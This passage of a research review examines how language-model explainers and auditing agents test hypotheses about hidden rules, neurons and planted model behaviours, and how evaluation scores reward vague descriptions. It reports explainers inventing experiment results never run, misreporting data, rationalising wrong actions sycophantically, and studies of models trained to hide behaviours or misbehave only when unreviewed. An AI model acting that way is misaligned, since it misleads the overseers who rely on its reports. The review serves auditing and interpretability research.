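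GPT-4o, at the opposite extreme, guessed the rule correctly on its first try in 9 of the 80 episodes and never found it in the other 71, despite 45 rounds of testing in each. All of its successes therefore came from its prior and the starting example.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of bias, as one of the paper's example dialogues illustrates. The starting set is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is "all numbers are even". The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal, tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, and keeps its guess when both fit. This guess partly overlaps the true rule instead of falling entirely within it, so a positive test such as 1, 3, 3 would have refuted it. The model missed its mistake because it kept using even numbers, as in the starting set. If it had tried 1, 3, 3, the ratio would have counted that query as confirmatory.

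Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but defend the ratio by arguing that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some of the rules are narrow, however, including "all numbers end with 1" and "all cube numbers". A model that guesses "decreasing order" when the rule is "all numbers end with 1" can refute its guess with a positive test.

### Instructions and training that reduce confirming queries

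Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In Dual-Goal, sets that fit the hidden rule are called DAX, all other sets are called MED, and the model has to find a rule for each. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". This may help because a positive test of the MED rule is also a negative test of the DAX rule, so a model that tries to confirm both of its guesses will make both kinds of test. In Think-in-Opposites, the model has to pick one feature of the previous example, construct a set with the opposite feature, and check whether it still fits. After 12, −36, −36, for example, the model might try a set whose last two numbers differ, such as 2, 4, 6.

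In the study's headline result, these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for the six models with thinking mode, where Dual-Goal added about 15 percentage points and Think-in-Opposites about 12. The five models without thinking mode averaged 19% without the instructions. Think-in-Opposites raised their success by about 6 points, and Dual-Goal lowered it by about 6. Neither produced a statistically significant change in their ratio of negative to positive tests. Telling an explainer to challenge its hypothesis may therefore help little if it answers without extended reasoning.

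Even for the thinking models, the extra negative tests may not explain the whole gain. Under Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. The instructions also made most models write more before each answer, and Think-in-Opposites suggests how to construct a query as well as why to make one.

A model might also succeed because it already expects the kind of rule that the researchers chose. In an appendix, Jhaveri and colleagues tested this by giving three Qwen3 models a list of rules that fitted the starting numbers and telling them that all were equally likely. The models had only four tests and five guesses in each of 96 episodes. The ratio of negative to positive tests still correlated with success, with a rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers conclude that the ratio reflects how well a model explores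 and not just a lucky prior.

The check is useful but weak. Telling a model that the options are equally likely doesn't ensure that it treats them that way, as Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments showed for stated probabilities. The correlation is also modest, and a much higher ratio did not always improve success. Under Think-in-Opposites, Qwen3-14B's ratio rose from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success stayed at 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the task had become too easy for the choice of tests to matter much.

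The list seems to have made a larger difference. With the plain instructions, Qwen3-8B found the rule in 69% of these episodes, compared with 21% in the main experiment, where it had 45 rounds but no list. The figures aren't directly comparable, because lucky guesses are more likely when the answer is on a short list. Still, a gap this large suggests that much of the original difficulty was in coming up with the right rule.

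Training can partly replace the instructions. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned models on tests a model had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, then gave them the plain instructions. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own tests, rose from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% when trained on its own tests, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. It rose to 59% when trained on the larger model's tests.

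They also tested the retrained models on a different puzzle, the Blicket test, in which certain objects switch on a machine and the model has to work out which objects matter and how they combine. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 77% without any training on this puzzle, but Qwen3-8B's hardly changed. The original Qwen3-32B reached 86% when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction for the Blicket test. So the larger model had learned something more general than a trick for number rules, although the direct instruction helped more than retraining.

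### Hidden categories in FalsifyBench

FalsifyBench uses words instead of numbers, which brings the task closer to describing a target that responds to a concept. Bertolazzi and colleagues took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. The player sees three items from a narrow category and must name a broader category that contains it. In one game the items are a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and *Tarsius glis* (a small primate). All three are vertebrates, but the answer is "animal". The player's first hypothesis is therefore likely to be too narrow, in which case only negative tests can refute it.

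Each of 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns. On each turn, the model either tested three new items, stating its hypothesis and reasons, or guessed the category. Another instance of the same model answered, so a model with poor knowledge of animals could give itself wrong answers. To check for this, a human annotator reviewed one answer to a test and one to a guess from every game. Most models answered accurately 85 to 95% of the time, and errors had no clear effect on winning.

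GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games, the most of any model, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Reasoning alone was not enough, since GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, won only 12%. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66 to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across the 12 models, those with a larger share of positive tests tended to be less successful (rank correlation −0.78).

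Positive testing is also linked to failure within individual models. This matters because the comparison across models covers only twelve, and stronger models could be better at everything. In the games GPT-5.2-Chat won, 20% of its tests were positive, compared with 50% in the games it lost. A statistical analysis of all 1,200 games, which allowed for differences between models, also found a strong link between positive testing and failure. The difficulty of the game may explain part of this link. When the answer was "artifact", most models won between 0 and 30% of games and also made the most positive tests. A player that can't think of a category broad enough to include guitars, warships and blankets will have trouble choosing a useful negative test.

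Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the hypotheses turn by turn, which Jhaveri and colleagues had not done. On every test turn, GPT-5-Mini compared the player's hypothesis with the true category and labelled it too narrow, too broad, partly overlapping, separate or correct. For almost every model, more than half of the hypotheses were too narrow, as the design intended. The researchers could then calculate the share of tests that refuted the player's hypothesis, which was 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, about 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18% for Llama-4-Maverick.

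Models that made more positive tests refuted their hypotheses less often, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Much of that correlation follows from the design, because a positive test can't refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. A more informative result is that GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games even though it refuted its hypotheses less often than GPT-OSS-20B. Refuting a hypothesis isn't enough to win, because the player still has to find a better one.

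Lost games often went wrong at that step. In the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, the share of hypotheses that partly overlapped the true category was 27 percentage points higher than in the games it won. Players also guessed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost. That figure may overstate the importance of these guesses, because lost games run for more turns and so give a player more chances to make one. Players may also resort to spelling because they have run out of better ideas.

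### From games to real models

FalsifyBench rewards negative testing by design, so a model that habitually tested outside its hypothesis would do well. But this habit would waste queries when its hypothesis was too broad. Descriptions of real models can have this fault, which Leo Gao noticed in GPT-4's early descriptions of neurons. An explainer whose hypothesis is "transport" when a neuron responds only to buses needs positive tests, such as lorries and ferries. A better instruction than "make more negative tests" would therefore be to think of at least one rival description and choose an input for which the two predict different responses.

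Feedback is also clearer in the games than in most real investigations. A number either fits the rule or doesn't, so one unexpected answer is enough to refute a guess. Real targets often return graded scores with some noise. If "ferry" scores 0.6, an explainer whose hypothesis is "road transport" can treat the result as an error, sometimes correctly. Repeating the query or trying several near misses reduces this ambiguity but uses more of the query budget.

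The games also have lenient rules for the final answer. In FalsifyBench, players are told when a guess is wrong, and Llama-4-Maverick made almost seven guesses per game, in effect using them as tests. Jhaveri and colleagues credit a model if it names the right rule even once in 45 rounds. An explainer studying a real target has to choose which hypothesis to report, with no one to confirm its description. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that some of the stronger models reached the correct category during a game but then abandoned it or ran out of turns without guessing it.

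On the other hand, the games may be harder than real targets in one respect. Their designers chose starting examples that would fit several rules or suggest the wrong one, whereas the obvious guess about a real target will often be correct. So the success rates in the games can't be used to estimate how often explainers go wrong. The logic in Klayman and Ha's table still applies to real targets, because it depends only on how the hypothesis relates to what the target does. If a description is too narrow, positive tests will never expose the error.

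### Direct evidence from auditing agents

Auditing agents, which look for unwanted behaviour in chat models, offer a more realistic test of how expectations affect queries. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten predictions. When the agent used ordinary conversation, at least one prediction was right in 35.5% of runs.

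In one condition, the investigator could also read summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, another auditing agent, had already held with the same target. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. Investigators that read the summaries sent the target about a third as many queries as those without access. In half of these runs, the investigator used its queries to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other investigators almost never raised. The overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

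Success rates on some kinds of model changed by more than the average, in both directions. Success on models that withhold information when users might harm animals fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. On models that defer to users who are wrong, it rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41. The summaries did contain evidence about the target, so the investigator had some reason to follow them. But they also led it to expect certain kinds of problems, and it then concentrated its queries on those and missed others it would otherwise have found. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't classify the queries as positive or negative, so their results can't show whether the investigator avoided tests that might have refuted its ideas.

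Some investigators had the right evidence and still formed the wrong hypothesis. One set of target models has a planted tendency to become steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators interpreted it as sycophancy, a familiar fault of chatbots, and missed the planted behaviour. A negative test, in which the user is gloomy or critical, might have helped. A sycophantic model should then become less enthusiastic, while a model with the planted behaviour should still become more so.

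The most successful tools in AuditBench left less of the choice of queries to the investigator. One of them, text completion, has the target model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. When investigators had to write the opening text themselves, they never used the tool in two thirds of runs, and overall success was about the same as with ordinary conversation. When another model generated a varied set of openings and ran them all, success rose to 58.0%. Similar support for two other tools brought success to 53.2% and 51.6%.

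Varying the prompts may help an explainer that keeps testing its own guess, but AuditBench doesn't isolate variety as the cause of the gains, because the supported tools also sent many more prompts. The gains also came mainly from targets trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour, and such a target may reproduce parts of those documents when it continues a text. No tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

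Expectations can also come from the instructions. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), Petri and the AuditBench investigator both received instructions to look for a preference, but the instructions didn't specify what the preference was for (owls, for example). This is a reasonable way to compare the same auditor on two versions of a model, since the hint is the same each time, but it can't show whether the auditor would have looked for a preference without the hint.

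A false expectation can lead an agent to the wrong conclusion even when it gathers good evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied language models that judge another agent's work and can use tools to check it. They added a false note, attributed to an authority, about the result of an earlier screening. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. Some judges checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, some invented support for the new verdict, and some stopped investigating at the first sign that the note was right. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it.

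Stopping early is a particular risk for interactive explainers, because they usually decide when they have enough evidence. Haklay and colleagues' agent has to list several hypotheses and give a reason for each experiment, but its run ends as soon as it returns a final hypothesis without requesting another experiment. Listing several hypotheses won't prevent an early stop if the agent only pursues the one it favours.

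An agent can also mention a counterargument without properly addressing it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that generated artificial data and reported that no model exceeded 85% accuracy on it. In its report, the agent raised the possibility that the artificial data was harder than real data, then dismissed it with three arguments that did not address the point. Accuracy had reached 100% in an earlier version of the agent's experiment, which used data with a stronger signal.

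## What the written description leaves out or invents

When researchers build a target to follow a rule they chose, they can compare an explainer's description with that rule. Such comparisons have found descriptions that give the general rule but miss an exception, replace the real category with a familiar one, or cite evidence the explainer never collected.

### What FIND contains

FIND made this comparison possible on a large scale. Schwettmann and colleagues generated 1,000 functions that take numbers, 1,000 that take strings of letters, and 275 that Vicuna-13B imitates by following written instructions. Earlier, OpenAI's evaluation had used 19 artificial neurons and SASC's had used 54 artificial targets.

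The numeric functions include straight lines, sine waves and absolute values. Some add random noise, and some behave differently inside one interval. A typical string function reverses a word and then changes every "a" to "b", so "apple" becomes "elppb". Of the 275 functions that Vicuna imitates, 140 respond to a single concept, such as road transport, and 60 respond to either of two concepts, such as winter sports or plants. The other 75 look up facts from 25 relations, such as country to capital or gemstone to colour. Each relation appears once in plain form and twice with a planted exception, where the function returns "undefined".

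Because Vicuna doesn't always follow its instructions, the "known" answers are slightly uncertain. On the fact functions, it was right 91.2% of the time on average. On the concept functions, the average score for words that people had listed as related ranged from 0.38 (for hiking) to 0.997 (for musical instruments). If an explainer fails to name hiking, the function it is describing may hardly respond to hiking.

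### Where GPT-4 failed

The GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of functions adequately, but this overall figure combines very different rates. Its programs reproduced the target's outputs to within a set error for 33% of numeric functions and matched the target exactly for 23% of string functions.

For concepts and facts, the explainer only had to describe the function in words. A separate model used the description to pick the matching item out of three, so guessing would score about 0.33. In the three conditions tested, the explainer made its own queries, read the results for ten inputs that people had supplied, or read those results and then made its own queries. Two of the ten inputs were related to the function and eight were not.

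| Explainer | Functions | Own queries only | Ten inputs only | Ten inputs, then own queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | Facts | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | Concepts | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | Facts | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-70b | Concepts | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-70b | Facts | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

On concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 0.56 to 0.89 once it had the ten inputs, and its own queries then brought no further improvement. Its main difficulty was therefore finding a word that the target responds to. Agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little if the concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*. This problem arises before any bias towards confirming queries, because an agent that has seen only low scores has no hypothesis to confirm.

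The published run on road transport began with "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". The list happened to include a road vehicle, "car", which scored 0.98. The same six words would probably have revealed nothing about a function for cryptocurrencies.

However, people who knew the answer chose the related inputs, so each one was a hint. The gain from 0.56 to 0.89 therefore doesn't measure what a better search would achieve.

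### The rule without its exception

Schwettmann and colleagues told the agents that some inputs might not follow the general rule and asked them to describe any such inputs. The agents still almost always missed the planted exceptions and described a function with an exception in much the same words as the plain version. The researchers give the example "maps countries to capitals" for a function that does so except in South America. GPT-4 still scored well on facts, partly because only two of the ten test items for each function with an exception came from the exception.

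The researchers think the agents probably tried too few inputs, which would explain why they missed small exceptions. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so ten countries chosen at random would miss it about half the time. But some of FIND's exceptions are large, covering every country in Asia, every book written after 1900 or every animal that lives on land. Ten varied inputs would usually include at least one that such an exception covers.

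Two other explanations are possible in those cases. Vicuna may sometimes have ignored the instruction to return "undefined". Its average accuracy of 91.2% doesn't rule this out, because it combines ordinary inputs and exceptions. Or an agent may have seen "undefined" and taken it for a malfunction, as someone who already believed the general rule would be likely to do.

AuditBench's chat models contain planted behaviours that resemble these exceptions. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation, because nothing prompted it to claim to work at Anthropic. They then gave it a tool that makes the target model write the user's messages. The target wrote messages from users who said they were from Anthropic, and the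 investigator followed up on this. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Some behaviours appear only under conditions so narrow that many more queries wouldn't reveal them. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions stated that nobody would review their responses. Under that condition, one of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour and collected 100 responses with each, but the five models showed signs of the behaviour no more often than five control models that didn't have it.

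An explainer that saw only those responses would have had to guess to report the planted behaviour correctly. Kane and colleagues could tell the two groups of models apart by briefly training them on examples of the misbehaviour, because the models with the planted behaviour learned it faster. But this test works only if the auditor already suspects a particular behaviour.

### A familiar category in place of the real one

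In the road-transport run, GPT-4's final description called the function "selective for ground transportation vehicles". This is close to the truth, but GPT-4's own results contradict it, because the train is a ground transportation vehicle and scored only 0.13. The car, bus and motorcycle all scored above 0.95, the scooter 0.54 and the bicycle 0.41. The description gives the car, bus, motorcycle and scooter as examples of high scores and the helicopter, submarine and spaceship as examples of low ones, but omits the train from both lists.

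"Road transport" would have fit every score, including the train's. English speakers commonly divide travel into land, sea and air, and GPT-4's queries followed that division. It tried an aeroplane, a helicopter, a boat and a submarine but only one rail vehicle, so the train's score was the only evidence against the familiar category of land transport. Even that score wasn't entirely clear, because it was somewhat higher than the 0.03 average for unrelated words on this function.

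The description may also be too narrow because it restricts the function to vehicles. GPT-4 never tried "motorway" or "traffic", which a function for road transport might well score highly.

Descriptions can also be too narrow, covering only the surface of the text. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of describing how one model's responses differ from another's. In one, a language model reads pairs of responses and summarises the differences. In the other, software searches for features that a separate model detects more often in one set of responses than in the other.

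One target model had been trained on risky financial advice and had become harmful more generally. The language model described it as a model that "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The feature-based method reported that it uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. Both descriptions mention the harm, but the second might lead a reader to look for a grammatical quirk.

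### Evidence that the explainer never collected

Llama-2 often skipped the experiment. Schwettmann and colleagues published a run in which Llama-2-13b-chat had to describe a function that responds to journalism. In a single message, before the function had returned anything, Llama-2 wrote that it had run the function on a diverse set of words. It reported made-up scores of 0.8 for "dog", 0.6 for "car", 0.4 for "tree" and 0.3 for "house", and concluded that the function responds to "objects and physical entities". The real function returns 0.02 on average for words unrelated to journalism.

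Llama-2's invented experiment looks much like a real one. All four of its words are among the six in GPT-4's actual first query about road transport, and its conclusion follows reasonably well from the scores. A reader with only the message would find little wrong with it, but a reader with a log of the function calls would immediately see that the experiment was never run.

When Llama-2-13b-chat chose its own queries, it scored 0.34 on concepts, no better than guessing. It scored 0.54 when given ten real results to read, so many of its failures came from a lack of evidence rather than an inability to summarise it.

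An explainer can also collect good evidence and misreport it. In another published run, the target was a smooth step:

f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2

The function's value stays near 9.7 for low x, falls between roughly x = 3 and x = 8, and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 queried every whole number from −50 to 50 and received 9.7 at 0, 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6. It then wrote that the fall happens between −6 and 0, "with some noise". The function has no noise, and at x = 3 GPT-4's program returns 0.7 where the function returns about 9.7.

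GPT-4 may have misread a long list or misplaced a minus sign, since nothing in its general knowledge favours −6. But it had read in its instructions that outputs could be noisy and that the function might behave differently in some interval. It reported both noise and an interval of "unexpected behavior", so those two findings may have come from the instructions. Because the mistake affects only a small part of the range from −128 to 128, FIND's error formula gives about 0.04 for this program, well under the 0.1 limit for success.

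Two years later, Geng and colleagues recorded GPT-4o's claim to have fitted an equation by "testing various combinations", which is the same kind of error as Llama-2's.

### Fluent justifications for wrong decisions

An explainer can also report the data accurately but draw an unjustified conclusion from it. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) studied explanations of a software agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. The agent uses active inference, which here means that it keeps an explicit estimate of demand and revises it by weighing each new reading against the existing estimate. At each hourly step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini received the old estimate, the new reading, the revised estimate, a forecast, the gap and the agent's action, and wrote one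 sentence to explain the action. The explainers had access to some of the agent's internal state as well as its inputs and outputs.

Raval and colleagues report three failures, and they consider the failure to flag false data the best supported. They added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten steps, which gradually pushed the agent's estimate off by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations from those steps contained any doubt about the readings or any suggestion to check them. One described the agent's increase in generation as "a routine response" to rising demand.

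This result is hard to interpret because the agent's estimate was off by about 400 megawatts on an ordinary day and each explainer saw only one step at a time. A careful human analyst with the same information might not have noticed anything. Raval and colleagues didn't try larger errors or compare the explainers with a simple statistical alarm, and they acknowledge that they would need to do both to show that the explainers lack the ability.

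Their figure of 80 to 95% measures a different failure, which they call sycophantic rationalisation. They gave each explainer 20 steps at which the agent had taken a wrong action and counted how often it justified the action. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did so 16 times each and Gemini 19 times, but the samples are too small to rank the three. The explanations cited correct figures but typically presented the mistake as caution about cost, smoothing of demand or following the forecast.

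An action counted as wrong if it moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand and the agent's own planner had rated an action in the other direction as better. The explainers saw neither the change in demand nor the planner's ratings. They had only a forecast, and if it pointed the wrong way, a justification based on it would have been reasonable. Raval and colleagues also asked the explainers why the agent chose its action, which presupposes a good reason, and didn't test a neutral question such as whether the action fitted the data.

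Raval and colleagues coded the explanations themselves by comparing the text with the known readings and actions. They wrote down exactly what counted as a wrong action only after running the experiment, and they have no record of how they chose the 20 cases from about eight days of data. The 80 to 95% is best read as the rate at which three older models went along with a leading question.

An attacker could also steer the explanations by planting text in the data's source field. The danger of all three failures depends on an operator believing the explanation, and the study tested no human operators.

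### Counting false claims about planted behaviour

The tests so far mostly measure what an explainer missed. A safety team also needs to know how many of the explainer's claims are false. AuditBench's success rate doesn't measure this, because one matching prediction out of ten is enough to count as a success.

With the best tool, 58.0% of runs succeeded. Even so, if each successful run contained exactly one matching prediction, only about 6% of all predictions would have matched. The true share could be higher, because several predictions in a run may describe the same behaviour in different words.

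An unmatched prediction isn't always false. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks their models had before training, so an investigator may correctly report one of those. Kempf and colleagues had the same problem with a version of Google's Gemma that researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. Neither of their methods found this assumption. Both instead correctly reported that the model's responses had become shorter and less detailed, a side effect of the training.

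The model never stated its assumption in response to the study's 1,000 ordinary user prompts, so the outputs contained nothing for either method to find. It would be a mistake to mark these descriptions as false because they don't match the planted behaviour.

Planted behaviours can also be weaker than their documentation suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 of their main models showed the planted behaviour more than the original model did. When Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller versions, based on Qwen3-14B, only 7 clearly showed their planted behaviour. An investigator that reports nothing unusual about one of the other six may be describing the model accurately, even though its report doesn't match the label.

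*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) directly counted false claims in models' descriptions of themselves. It compared two kinds of adapter, small add-ons that train a model to report its own hidden behaviour. The older kind learns from a collection of models with known planted behaviours, and an auditor then attaches it to a new model. For the other kind, Kutsyk and Zieliński built a separate adapter for each model from the data used to train that model. They tested both kinds on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with different planted behaviours and one version with none.

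With the older adapter, 59% of responses reported a behaviour that the model didn't have. The new adapter reduced this to 29%. The older adapter's accuracy also varied between behaviours, from 0% to 100%. For the behaviours where it was 0%, more than 95% of responses named a wrong behaviour instead of reporting that none was found.

These rates don't apply to an outside explainer that works from queries, because the adapters change the model's internals and the new adapter also depends on its training data. Its training exercises may encourage false reports, since they include answers that already begin by agreeing that something is unusual. An outside investigator faces similar pressure when it is told that the target has a planted behaviour and that it must make ten predictions.

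The model being described can supply false evidence. In AuditBench, one tool alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary conversation. An investigator could report such confessions accurately and still end up with a false description of the model.

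Kempf and colleagues also used a measure that needs no planted behaviour, called the acceptance rate. It is the share of an explainer's descriptions that a separate language model accepts after checking them against the data the explainer used. A low rate means that the data don't support many of the descriptions, which is the main sign of confabulation. The rate was usually higher for the language model that read pairs of responses than for the feature-based method, and much higher on the Gemma model. A high rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the judging model may have the same priors as the explainer.

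### Stated confidence

False claims would do less damage if explainers expressed more doubt about their wrong descriptions than about their right ones. Researchers could test whether they do by asking for a probability with each claim and checking, for example, whether about 90% of the claims given a 90% probability are true. FIND, AuditBench and the electricity study can't show whether explainers do this, because they score claims without regard to how sure the explainer was.

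Individual descriptions give some reason for caution. GPT-4 ended its account of the smooth step by noting that its program "may not cover every intricate detail of the real function". This caveat applies to almost any approximation and doesn't indicate that the program puts the fall in the wrong place. GPT-4 stated the "ground transportation" description without reservation, although the train had scored 0.13.

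An explainer may also express doubt about the wrong thing. When Raval and colleagues counted warnings about the false demand readings, they excluded words such as "likely" and "possibly", because the explainer used them to express uncertainty about the agent's situation while still accepting the readings. A single probability for the whole description would have a similar weakness. "Ground transportation vehicles" is right about buses and wrong about trains, so a figure of 80% would be hard to score. Separate probabilities for several named inputs would be easier to check against the target.

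## Why common scores reward plausible descriptions

Researchers rarely ask an explainer for separate probabilities that they could check in this way. They usually give the whole description a single score, then use that score to compare methods or decide which descriptions to trust.

If the target responds only to road transport, the description "transport" gives wrong predictions only for ferries, trains and aircraft. The mistake can lower the score only if the test includes inputs like these, and the common tests mostly leave them out.

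### Predicted outputs against real ones

Bills and colleagues introduced the best-known score, called simulation. GPT-4 reads the description and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond at each point in a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real outputs, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, write in this form:

r = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

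Here n is the number of inputs, aᵢ is the target's real output on input i, and cᵢ is the output predicted from the description. The μ terms are the averages of the two sets of outputs, and the σ terms are their standard deviations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real outputs, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Scale doesn't affect the score, so predictions that are all half the right size still score 1.

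Over a full set of inputs, the formula does penalise a description that is too broad. Suppose a list of 1,000 words includes 10 means of transport, 5 of them road vehicles, and the target returns 1 for the road vehicles and 0 for everything else. The description "road transport" scores 1, while "transport" scores 0.71 because it wrongly predicts a 1 for the other five means of transport.

But simulation takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues calculated each score from only ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The equivalent test here would use the five road vehicles and five random words. "Transport" would then also score 1, unless the random words included one like "ferry", which has a probability of about 2.5%.

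Huang, Geiger and colleagues make the same argument in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), using a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but if one text in a thousand contains "2001", five random texts will reveal the error only about 0.5% of the time.

A description can also score well when it leaves out necessary context. For example, a unit may respond to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for this work, points out that a predictor given a broad description could mark "stop" wherever it occurs and still achieve a high correlation.

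The score also depends on which model makes the predictions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B for the same descriptions. A capable predictor can fill gaps in a vague description with its own guesses, and correct guesses raise the description's score. Many early descriptions left such gaps. Huang and colleagues report that over 30% of those from Bills and colleagues' method contain the phrase "related to". Another reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark.

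### Tests on the highest-scoring inputs

In a common test, people see the inputs that activate the target most strongly and judge whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this test measures only recall, which is the share of activating inputs that fit the description. It does not measure precision, which is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the target.

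Their example is a target that responds to pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column of the table gives the number of images that both fit the description and activate the target, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
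| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rater who sees only the three images that activate the target has no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal", since both descriptions fit all three. The images of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo would distinguish the two descriptions, but the test doesn't include them.

Precision has the opposite weakness, because "dog" gets a perfect score. This affects tests that generate new inputs from the description and check whether the target responds to them. SASC, the one-shot method from 2023, scores its candidate descriptions in roughly this way. If it proposed "buses" for a road-transport target, the target would respond to the generated texts about buses, but the test would not reveal that the target also responds to lorries.

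Selecting the strongest examples can mislead the explainer too, and a test on similar examples then hides the error. Paulo and colleagues studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that a second network extracts from a language model. They wrote some descriptions from each feature's strongest examples and others from examples across its whole range. They tested the descriptions on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its range, and 100 that didn't. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were more concise and specific, but they missed more of the texts with weaker activation. Paulo and colleagues note that a test on only the most activating texts would not have shown this. Some of the descriptions based on the whole range were too broad.

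Detection, one of their scores, measures how well a language model can use the description to tell which texts activate the feature. Some of the texts don't, so a description that is too broad can lose marks. Detection also costs at most a fifth as much as simulation, so researchers can test more texts. However, in EleutherAI's account of the method, the non-activating texts are chosen at random. If a feature responds to road transport, a random text is far more likely to be about cookery or football than about ferries, so the test may not reveal that "transport" is too broad a description. Paulo and colleagues list the choice of non-activating texts as something to improve.

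### High-scoring descriptions under a stricter test

Huang and colleagues checked how much these weaknesses mattered in practice. They randomly sampled 300 descriptions from the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6% of all the neurons that Bills and colleagues had described.

For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence. If the description was right, the neuron should respond to all 20. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them. The researchers then checked the test sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

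On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two and is low if either is low, averaged 0.56. Descriptions assigned to random neurons scored 0, so the originals contained real information. But a neuron described as "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday and not to one about Thursday. It also responded to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

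The test counts any activation above zero as a response. Bills and colleagues' examples emphasised strong activations, so some of the shortfall in recall may come from weak responses that the descriptions weren't meant to cover. The low threshold can't explain the low precision, because it makes a neuron more likely to count as responding.

Among the 300 descriptions, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so an original score of 0.95 gave no more assurance than one of 0.8. Simulation scores may still be informative in general, since all 300 original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

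These error rates come from a 2023 explainer and a small, old target model, so they can't be applied to current systems. The sampling problem behind them can still arise wherever researchers score descriptions the same way. When OpenAI released the work, Bills and colleagues themselves warned that high-scoring explanations "could do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts", meaning texts unlike those in the test.

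### Judging similarity to a reference text

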